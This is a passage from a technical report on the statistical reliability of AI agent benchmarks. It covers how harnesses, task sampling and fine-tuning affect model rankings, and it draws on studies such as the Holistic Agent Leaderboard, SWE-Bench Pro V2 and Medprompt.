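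The residual variance, $\sigma_e^2$, covers random variation between runs and any effect specific to one combination of task, model and harness. The statistical model fixes it at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale.

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that is signal:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

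It runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that the same models or systems would get if a tester could average over every task (and, when ranking models, every harness) of the kind sampled. For a test in which every model runs the same $n_x$ tasks in the same $n_h$ harnesses, the reliability of the ranking of models is:

$$\text{Rel}_{\text{models}} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{xm}^2}{n_x} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mh}^2}{n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_x n_h}}$$

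The variances $\sigma_x^2$, $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_{xh}^2$ don't appear because they belong to effects that help or hurt every model equally. Adding tasks shrinks two of the three error terms, but only adding harnesses shrinks $\sigma_{mh}^2/n_h$.

For complete systems, the harness terms move into the signal:

$$\text{Rel}_{\text{systems}} = \frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_{mh}^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_{mh}^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{xm}^2 + \sigma_{xh}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n_x}}$$

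### A worked illustration

Suppose the variances on some benchmark are as follows. The numbers are invented except for the residual.

| Source of variation | Symbol | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Models | $\sigma_m^2$ | 1 |
| Task-by-model interaction | $\sigma_{xm}^2$ | 1 |
| Model-by-harness interaction | $\sigma_{mh}^2$ | 0.5 |
| Harnesses | $\sigma_h^2$ | 0.3 |
| Task-by-harness interaction | $\sigma_{xh}^2$ | 0.3 |
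| Residual | $\sigma_e^2$ | 3.29 |

With 50 tasks and one harness, the reliability for models is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{3.29}{50}} = \frac{1}{1.586} \approx 0.63$$

With the same 50 tasks, the reliability for systems is:

$$\frac{1 + 0.3 + 0.5}{1.8 + \frac{1 + 0.3 + 3.29}{50}} = \frac{1.8}{1.892} \approx 0.95$$

So the same test can rank systems very well but models only moderately well. If the effects are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.63 for models means the test puts two randomly chosen models in the wrong order about 21% of the time. With a reliability of 0.95 for systems, it puts two randomly chosen systems in the wrong order about 7% of the time.

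*Ask Which, Not How Good* gives the smallest difference that a test can detect with 95% confidence as $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance. Here that is about 0.84 log-odds for systems and 2.1 for models. If the weaker of two models passes a typical task half the time, the stronger one would have to pass it about 89% of the time for the test to reliably tell them apart. For two systems, the threshold would be 70%.

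Adding more tasks hardly helps the ranking of models. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, two error terms vanish but the reliability is only 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Running the original 50 tasks in three harnesses instead raises it to 0.83. That triples the number of runs, but 150 tasks in one harness would take just as many runs and give only 0.65. Even 17 tasks in each of three harnesses, or 51 runs per model, would give 0.78.

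The results also depend on which models are being ranked. If the models were half as spread out, $\sigma_m^2$ would fall to 0.25 and the reliability with 50 tasks and one harness would fall to 0.30, even though the test was the same.

### What the leaderboards support

Hardy and colleagues fitted this kind of model to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project of Princeton researchers that covers nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting each effort setting separately) and 13 harnesses. The other 13 benchmarks came from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks, which served only as a check on a pooled analysis. The results for individual benchmarks are therefore for the nine:

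| Benchmark | Models | Harnesses | Model–harness pairs tested | Reliability, systems | Reliability, models | Reliability, models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
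| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks systems with a reliability of at least 0.935, but the reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from published papers by running the authors' code, ranks models fairly reliably, while Online-Mind2Web, which sets tasks on live websites, hardly does. At a reliability of 0.148, a test puts two randomly chosen models in the wrong order about 37% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

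Adding tasks would help very little. An unlimited number would add at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks. It would add 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300.

Reporting these estimates to three decimal places overstates their precision. Six of the nine benchmarks used only two harnesses, and the other three used three. Many model–harness combinations are also missing. On USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two did. With so little overlap, there is almost no direct evidence about whether changing the harness would reorder the models, so the estimates rely on the statistical model's assumptions instead.

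The main analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a weak assumption about the size of each variance and updates it with the data. These assumptions matter, because fitting the same equation by a conventional method, without them, gives an estimated variance between models of zero on USACO and AssistantBench. Hardy and colleagues regard such zeros as a symptom of sparse data. That seems right, since it is hard to believe that 18 models are equally good at finding information on the web. The gap between the two kinds of reliability remains under the conventional method. Putting its estimates for AssistantBench into the formulas above gives a reliability of about 0.82 for systems and zero for models.

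The study also estimated how well two harnesses agree about the order of the models. This *inter-harness reliability* is:

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{xm}^2/n_x}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{xm}^2/n_x + \sigma_{mh}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_x}$$

Agreement between harnesses ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so harnesses probably agree more on some benchmarks than on others. On Online-Mind2Web, though, the two harnesses might agree moderately well or not at all.

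This range is nearly the same as the range for models in the table, and it shouldn't count as separate evidence. For a test with one harness, the two formulas differ only by the small term $\sigma_{xm}^2/n_x$ in the numerator. In the worked illustration, they give 0.64 and 0.63.

Most of the benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. Results from two general-purpose harnesses might well agree more closely than results from a general-purpose harness and a specialised one. A reader therefore can't tell from these figures whether a model's rank would stay the same after a switch between two ordinary coding agents. Factorial experiments, which run every model in every harness, are better suited to that question.

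### Pooling benchmarks

To rank models on agentic tasks in general rather than on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues fitted one larger statistical model to all nine benchmarks, with extra terms for models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running the whole set costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

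They checked the pooled estimates of model quality against rankings on four outside benchmarks, after removing overlapping tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for simple average scores. The pooled estimates agreed more closely with all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

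Much of the benefit of pooling comes from CORE-Bench Hard. Without it, the projected signal-to-noise ratio falls below the study's minimum for detection. So adding a benchmark that separates models poorly may not help much.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to measures of safety, again with models as the object of measurement. Its design was more balanced, with four harnesses and four benchmarks, but the complete part of the data covered only five models. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The projected reliability with eight harnesses and twelve benchmarks was 0.51. The interval is too wide to show that a combined score is useless, but it gives little reason to base a deployment decision on one.

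### When the two scores come from different studies

All the reliabilities so far assume that the models or systems faced the same tasks. The ranking of models also assumes that they ran in the same harnesses, so task difficulty and harness quality drop out of the formula for models. If one study used easier questions or a better harness than the other, those differences don't cancel.

The illustration can be extended to show the effect. It needs one more number, the variance in difficulty between tasks, $\sigma_x^2$. A value of 6 is realistic, since the pooled analysis put it at about 5.8. Suppose each of two studies tests a model on 50 tasks in one harness, and both choose their tasks and harnesses at random from the same populations. The reliability of a comparison between the models is then:

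| | Same harness | Different harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Same 50 tasks | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Different sets of 50 tasks | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The bottom right figure comes from adding every source of error:

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{xm}^2}{n_x} + \dfrac{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_{mh}^2}{n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma_{xh}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n_x n_h}} = \frac{1}{2.012} \approx 0.50$$

Hardy and colleagues use this formula for what they call absolute reliability, which measures whether a model's score, rather than its rank, would stay the same under other tasks and harnesses. So the formula for the third claim, that X would score about this much elsewhere, is also the right one for comparing models across unmatched studies. On the nine benchmarks, absolute reliability was consistently lower than the reliability of rankings. For several it stayed near zero however many tasks were added.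 (They calculated it from raw pass rates instead of log-odds, so the values aren't directly comparable with those in the table of benchmarks.)

In the illustration, the fall from 0.63 to 0.50 is fairly modest, and the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order rises from about 21% to 25%. The effect could easily be larger in practice. In the pooled analysis, the variance between harnesses was roughly 0.6, twice the value in the illustration, although that estimate is very uncertain. Harnesses also aren't assigned at random in the studies people want to compare. When one team has spent months engineering a pipeline and the other has used a bare prompt, the difference between harnesses favours the first team's model, and a formula for random error can't correct that bias.

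## How orchestration changes scores

Whether a harness raises a model's score depends on why the model was failing. Better summaries may help a lot if the model loses information it found forty turns earlier, but they will help little if it can't solve the problem even with that information.

Harnesses also differ in how much they leave to the model. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes harnesses in which the model picks every action from those with a fixed workflow. In a fixed workflow, the model produces the result of each stage, but the harness controls which stage comes next and when the run ends.

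### How a harness helps or hurts

Product harnesses combine many design choices, so swapping one product for another doesn't show which choice mattered. Wang and colleagues therefore built MH-Lab, a small harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. They ran it on their medical tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B.

When the context fills up, MH-Lab normally asks the model to summarise its older history. The limit was 65,536 tokens per request. Without summaries, Qwen's history exceeded that limit in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and its average score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. GPT-OSS's fell from 0.18 to 0.01. On the shorter calculator tasks, neither model's score changed by more than 0.01. The five product harnesses in the main experiment had more context space and summarised in only 2–5% of runs, so summaries can't explain much of the difference between them.

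The way a harness presents its tools can also affect scores. A long list of tool descriptions takes up context, so some harnesses hide the tools behind a search function. In MH-Lab's version, the model had to call any tool it found through a general-purpose command, but the models tended to call the tool directly by name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 calculator runs, and Qwen used three times as many tokens for the same score. GPT-OSS scored lower on all four kinds of task. In Hermes, one of the product harnesses, turning off tool search raised Qwen's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 browser tasks.

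Sometimes the harness's instructions contradict the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark's instructions are to return a blank if the agent can't find the answer, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark a separate field "false". Some models then explained in the answer field why they had no answer, which lowered their accuracy.

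A planning tool can affect how long a model keeps going. MH-Lab lets the model write a plan and shows it the plan on every turn. Without the tool, GPT-OSS's median browser run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen's score on the same tasks didn't change.

Running models in the same harness doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison, because the harness may do the work that was supposed to distinguish them. ComtradeBench asks an agent to download trade records page by page from an unreliable data service, retrying failed requests, then remove duplicates and submit the rest. Its original harness did all of this. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in that harness on one task, and all seven submitted identical files with a perfect score. When the models had to do these steps themselves,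 four still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

Self-checking can catch a missing or faulty result before the run ends. In a follow-up test by Wang and colleagues, ZeroClaw's reminder about a missing answer file raised Qwen's score from 0.42 to 0.51 on tasks that involve finding a fact in a long patient history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents had roughly twice the odds of solving a task if they ran tests after their last edit, with the harness, programming language and length of the run held constant. This is only a correlation, and an agent may be more likely to test its work when it already has a promising solution.

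Stopping rules determine what happens when a model gets stuck. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three coding harnesses and sorted the failures by type. OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 6 of 50 runs with one model and 8 of 50 with the other. The other two harnesses, Goose and OpenCode, had no such failures.

These last two mechanisms may explain much of the difference between product harnesses. For five models on the calculator and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues compared how often each harness produced an answer with how good the answers were on questions that every harness had answered. In eight of the ten model-task combinations, scores on these shared questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 across harnesses, while the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 0.54. On these tasks, a good harness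 mostly helped the model produce an answer and did much less to make the answer correct.

### Three similar models in three harnesses

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models have comparable ability. They tested this by running every combination of three models, three harnesses and 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with at most 50 steps per task.

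The minimal harness kept the full history, up to 200,000 tokens, gave long descriptions of every tool, and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness cut the context to 32,000 tokens by summarising old steps and retrieving the relevant ones. It also shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed calls up to three times. The full harness added a check after every step, monitored for repeated actions, and could return to an earlier state after an error.

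| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Judging from the logs, the scores probably rose because the improved harness kept the model to a narrower range of actions, and the full harness's checks flagged failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted its work. In the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information, or broke something that had worked before.

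Zhang, Xu and colleagues summarise the grid with two numbers. *Harness variance* (HV) is the variance of a model's three scores across harnesses, averaged over the models. *Model variance* (MV) is the variance of a harness's three scores across models, averaged over the harnesses. HV was 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the MV of 2.37.

Both numbers include the interaction between model and harness, as Wang and colleagues prove. If $V_m$, $V_h$ and $V_{mh}$ are the variances due to the models, the harnesses and their interaction, then:

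$$\text{HV} = V_h + V_{mh} \qquad\qquad \text{MV} = V_m + V_{mh}$$

Applying this to the nine scores above gives $V_h \approx 16.7$, $V_m \approx 0.6$ and $V_{mh} \approx 1.8$. About three quarters of what the paper calls model variance is therefore interaction, some of which may be noise. Averaged over the three harnesses, the models scored 59.0%, 58.2% and 57.2%, so even a small harness effect would have outweighed the differences between them.

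### Do the rankings really reverse?

The most worrying claim in the paper for anyone who reads leaderboards is that changing the harness often changes which model wins. There are three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, which makes nine opportunities for a reversal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six. The gaps between the models, in percentage points, show where they come from:

| Comparison | Minimal | Improved | Full |
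|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 minus GLM-5.1 | +2.5 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM-5.1 minus Kimi K2.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 minus Kimi K2.6 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 |

Each row contains two reversals. Three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one success in 200 attempts. Both reversals in the bottom row occur only because Kimi beat GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved harness. The third, between GLM and Kimi from the minimal to the improved harness, depends on GLM's half-point lead.

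The two separate runs confirm how fragile these three are. In the first run, GLM and Kimi tied at 52% in the minimal harness, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi tied at 59% in the improved one. That leaves three reversals in the first run, compared with six in the second.

The other three reversals appear in both runs, so they are less likely to be accidents of a single run. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, so they don't test whether the order would hold on other tasks. If two models get different results on 15 of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores in one run has a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points. Averaging two runs narrows the margin somewhat, but most of the gaps in the table are 3 points or less. The best-supported reversal is between GLM and Kimi, where a 2.5-point deficit becomes a 5-point lead, and even that could be partly due to the choice of tasks.

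The paper also cites a search tool, WarpGrep, that added 2.1 to 2.2 points to various models' scores on another benchmark and supposedly changed the order of two of them. Gains this similar could reorder two models that both had the tool only if their original scores were within about a tenth of a point of each other, but the order could easily change if only one model had it.

In each of the two runs, all three models scored at least 8 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. The grid therefore shows that a harness can change a score by much more than the gap between similar models. It is weaker evidence that the order of the models depends on the harness.

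### Experiments with smaller effects

Wang and colleagues' main experiment was larger and used a more varied group of models, running five open-weight models in five product harnesses. For each of four kinds of task, they split the variance of the average scores by source, then averaged the results across the four. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

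These averages combine tasks with very different results. On the patient-history tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance. GPT-OSS scored 0.36 on them in ZeroClaw and 0.80 in Claude Code. Models rarely succeeded on the tasks that involved complex clinical data, and differences between repeated runs accounted for more of the variance there than the model did.

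No harness was best for every model. On the calculator tasks, Hermes did best with three of the models, Claude Code with one and Codex with one. But most of these leads were small. The best harness had a statistically clear advantage over the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task, both of them Claude Code with GPT-OSS.

Dan and colleagues report an even smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of 642 software tasks. They ran three open-weight models at their highest reasoning settings in three harnesses, with one counted attempt per task. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

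| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness hardly mattered for GLM and Kimi, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi. Dan and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in single results (solved or not solved) to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the harness and 0.4% to the interaction. The remaining 65% is unexplained.

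The harness also affected how many tokens Kimi used per solved task, which was 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent but only 1.3 million in Pi. GLM used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses.

Vats and Golev found a similar pattern in scores, but a far larger difference in token use. They tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using three harnesses. Qwen scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two. MiniMax scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two, and even that 8-point gap has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. But OpenCode, one of the other harnesses, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

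That 40-fold gap calls for some caution because each harness reported its own token count. The published figures work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn for Qwen in Goose and about 26,000 in OpenCode. Goose's figure is surprisingly low for a harness that loads a list of the project's files at the start and has to keep the model informed of its progress. Goose may use that few tokens, but its counter may also leave out text that OpenCode's includes. Vats and Golev mention accounting differences as a possible contributor. There is also a small mismatch between the numbers of solved tasks in their table of failures and the reported pass rates for four of the six pairings.

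### Larger gaps and noisier evidence

The biggest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, cited by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The leaderboard tested models in SWE-agent, which has an interface designed for editing code, and in a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

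Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't one of the nine models in Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 paper about the leaderboard, so its scores presumably come from a later update. The paper's results still support the direction of the effect. SWE-agent beat the general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on that benchmark, and a specialised harness for reproducing research beat the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard.

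Part of a score gap between harnesses could come from software faults. Kapoor and colleagues report having to fix several harnesses that stopped working when OpenAI removed an option from the interface to o3 and o4-mini. They also note that a harness can fail silently, which makes the model look worse than it is. A tester who swaps harnesses therefore has to check that the new one works with the model before attributing a change in score to the harness's design.

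Some comparisons change the harness and the model together. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of harnesses on cost with two systems whose accuracy on Online-Mind2Web differed by only two points. GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577. Because the models also differ, the ninefold gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so a comparison using only one of these harnesses would favour one company's models.

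Regression results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) suggest a similar interaction on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research. In one subset of the data, moving from the first harness to the third raised the log-odds of success by 1.29 for the reference model but lowered them by 0.84 for Claude's small Haiku model. In another subset, the reference model's gain was only 0.08. The choice of runs to include can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of harnesses.

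Zhang, Motaali and colleagues' experiment on τ-bench shows how easily noise can look like a harness effect. They ran three models in the four harnesses that come with this customer-service benchmark, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues estimate that the noise in a single attempt is about as large as this spread, and none of their tests found a statistically significant difference. With 15 tasks per combination of harness and model, the experiment can't show which of the two matters more. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in single results and the model for 0.8%, but if neither had any effect, chance alone would still give the harnesses something like 1–2% and the models about 1%. They present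 the figures only as an ordering on this particular grid.

### Why the results disagree

The four factorial experiments with usable scores for every combination differ in ways that affect how important the harness looks. In the HV/MV column, which uses Zhang, Xu and colleagues' measure, a value above 1 means that changing the harness moved scores more than changing the model did. Gaps are in percentage points.

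| Experiment | Models × harnesses | Scores | Gap between a model's best and worst harness | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3 × 3 | 52–66% | 8.5 to 13.0 | 7.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro, 50 tasks | 2 × 3 | 38–50% | 2 to 8 | 0.69 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | 3 × 3 | 84–98% | 0.9 to 7.5 | 0.22 |
| Medical tasks, 107 tasks | 5 × 5 | 0–86% | 4 to 44 | 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the kind of task |

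(The scores and gaps for the medical tasks cover the three models for which the main results give full figures.)

The results disagree partly because some experiments compared a wider range of harnesses than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed a graded series, from a deliberately bare harness to one with every protection they could add. The other experiments mostly used finished products whose developers had already dealt with the obvious problems. Without the bare harness, Zhang, Xu and colleagues' ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3 (or 4.5 after a correction for the smaller number of harnesses), so the harness still matters more than the model.

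HV/MV also depends on which models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard were within a point of each other. That suits their claim, which concerns comparable models, but it also guarantees a small MV. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, the ratio is 0.22 for all three models but 0.81 (or 0.61 after the same kind of correction) when Inkling, the weakest, is excluded, even though the harnesses and tasks are the same. On the patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.64 for all five models but 1.45 for three of them.

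Both choices are valid. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid is relevant to a buyer deciding between two frontier models, because those models are similar. Someone comparing a small model in an engineered pipeline with a much larger one can't assume from it that the harness matters more than the model.

Gaps between harnesses also shrink as scores approach 100%, because a model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored only 1.7 points higher with its best harness than with its worst, but had about 42% fewer failures. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid, GLM-5.1 gained 13 points and had about 27% fewer failures. The two gains are almost equal in log-odds, at 0.57 and 0.54.

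That comparison overstates the strength of the evidence for Kimi, whose gain comes from a net difference of just 11 tasks. The ceiling doesn't explain everything either. Dan and colleagues report separate results for 51 especially hard tasks, where the models had more room to improve. GLM-5.3 still solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness, while Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of about 22 percentage points. Some models seem to perform well across harnesses more reliably than others.

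The largest disagreement, though, arises mostly because one study analysed individual results and the other analysed averages. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance to the harness, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues' figures imply that it accounts for most of theirs. Dan and colleagues analysed single pass-or-fail results, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues analysed averages over 100 tasks, and averaging cancels out most of the variation between tasks.

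A single result with a probability $p$ of success has variance $p(1-p)$. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid the average success rate was about 58%, so the variance of a single result was about 0.243, or 2,430 squared percentage points. The variance due to the harness was 16.7, which is only 0.7% of that. The same conversion works in the other direction for SWE-Bench Pro V2:

| | Model | Harness | Interaction |
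|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified grid, share of variance in averages | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified grid, share of variance in single results | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, share of variance in averages | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, share of variance in single results | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

When measured the same way, the harness's share of the variance in single results was only about twice as large in one experiment as in the other. But the model's share was over 100 times as large on SWE-Bench Pro V2 as in the other experiment, mainly because of Inkling.

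The share of variance in single results that the harness explains is useful for predicting whether one attempt at one task will succeed. Task difficulty and luck matter far more than the harness for that prediction. Leaderboards and published comparisons report averages, so the share of variance in averages is more relevant to them. A harness that explains 0.7% of the variance in single results can still move an average by 10 points.

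### What a reader can assume about an unknown harness

In these experiments, the gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from under 1 point to 44 points. The larger gaps tend to come from experiments where one harness left a basic problem unsolved, such as the model never submitting its answer or repeatedly misusing the interface. Two well-maintained coding harnesses may give nearly the same score with a strong model, but Inkling's results in Pi show that this isn't safe to assume for every model.

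So there is no standard amount to subtract from Study A's 81% to account for its more elaborate orchestration. Its 5-point lead over Study B is well within the range of harness effects, but that doesn't show that the orchestration caused it. A more elaborate harness also isn't always better. Hiding tools behind a search function was meant to save context, but in MH-Lab it increased one model's token use and reduced the other's accuracy. Unless Study A also tested its small model in a simpler harness, readers can't tell whether its harness raised the score substantially, made no difference, or lowered it.

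## How fine-tuning and architecture confound comparisons

Study A's developers fine-tuned their small model on the test's subject, while Study B's large model had no such training. Fine-tuning can raise a score in several ways, and readers can't tell from the score which of them raised it.

The most obvious way fine-tuning can raise a score is by adding knowledge. A model trained on several thousand solved dosage questions may know more about drugs afterwards. Fine-tuning can also teach the answer format, so that a model that used to reply with a rambling paragraph now gives the single letter needed for scoring. Or it can fit the model to one harness, for instance if the training documents have the same layout as those the harness's search step supplies. New knowledge should still help on a differently worded test. Skill with the answer format helps only on tests that share the format, and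 a good fit with one harness may not help in another.

An early experiment suggests that when a model is trained on a benchmark's training set, knowledge can account for only a small part of the gain in its score. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) trained four models on the training sets of benchmarks. GPT-Neo-1.3B had seen very little Chinese in its original training, yet its score on a Chinese test rose from 24.18 to 48.62. It seems unlikely that the model had learned to read Chinese well. Training on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, raised MMLU scores but lowered scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics.

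### Giving every model the same training

This problem can arise even when developers don't openly fine-tune a model. They may mix exam-style questions into the original training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

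They tested 56 base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but have had no declared fine-tuning. To compare models of different sizes, they related each model's accuracy $A$ to $C$, the amount of computation in its original training:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to exceed it. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

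Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had scored at chance level and gained more than 10 points.

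A check using only the older models compared them with copies fine-tuned on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the gap between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the difference again.

Another of their experiments helps to separate the effect of answer format from that of knowledge. ARC Challenge (a set of school-level questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) usually score a model by which of four answers it rates as the most likely continuation, without listing the options together in the prompt. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method. But when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Since the questions were the same, this lead probably came from skill at multiple-choice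 tests rather than greater knowledge.

Equal fine-tuning has two drawbacks as a remedy. It measures what a model could do after training for the task, which may not matter to someone who will use the models as sold. It also requires access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, which rules out many of the models people most want to compare. For Studies A and B, it would mean fine-tuning the large model on the same data as the small one.

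### A prompted general model against a specialised one

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, had the best published scores on medical exam questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it using GPT-4 with a prompting method called Medprompt and no medical fine-tuning.

Medprompt begins with the benchmark's training questions. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each one, and the program discards every example with a wrong answer. For each test question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them into the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

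| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, five fixed examples | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 81.8% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
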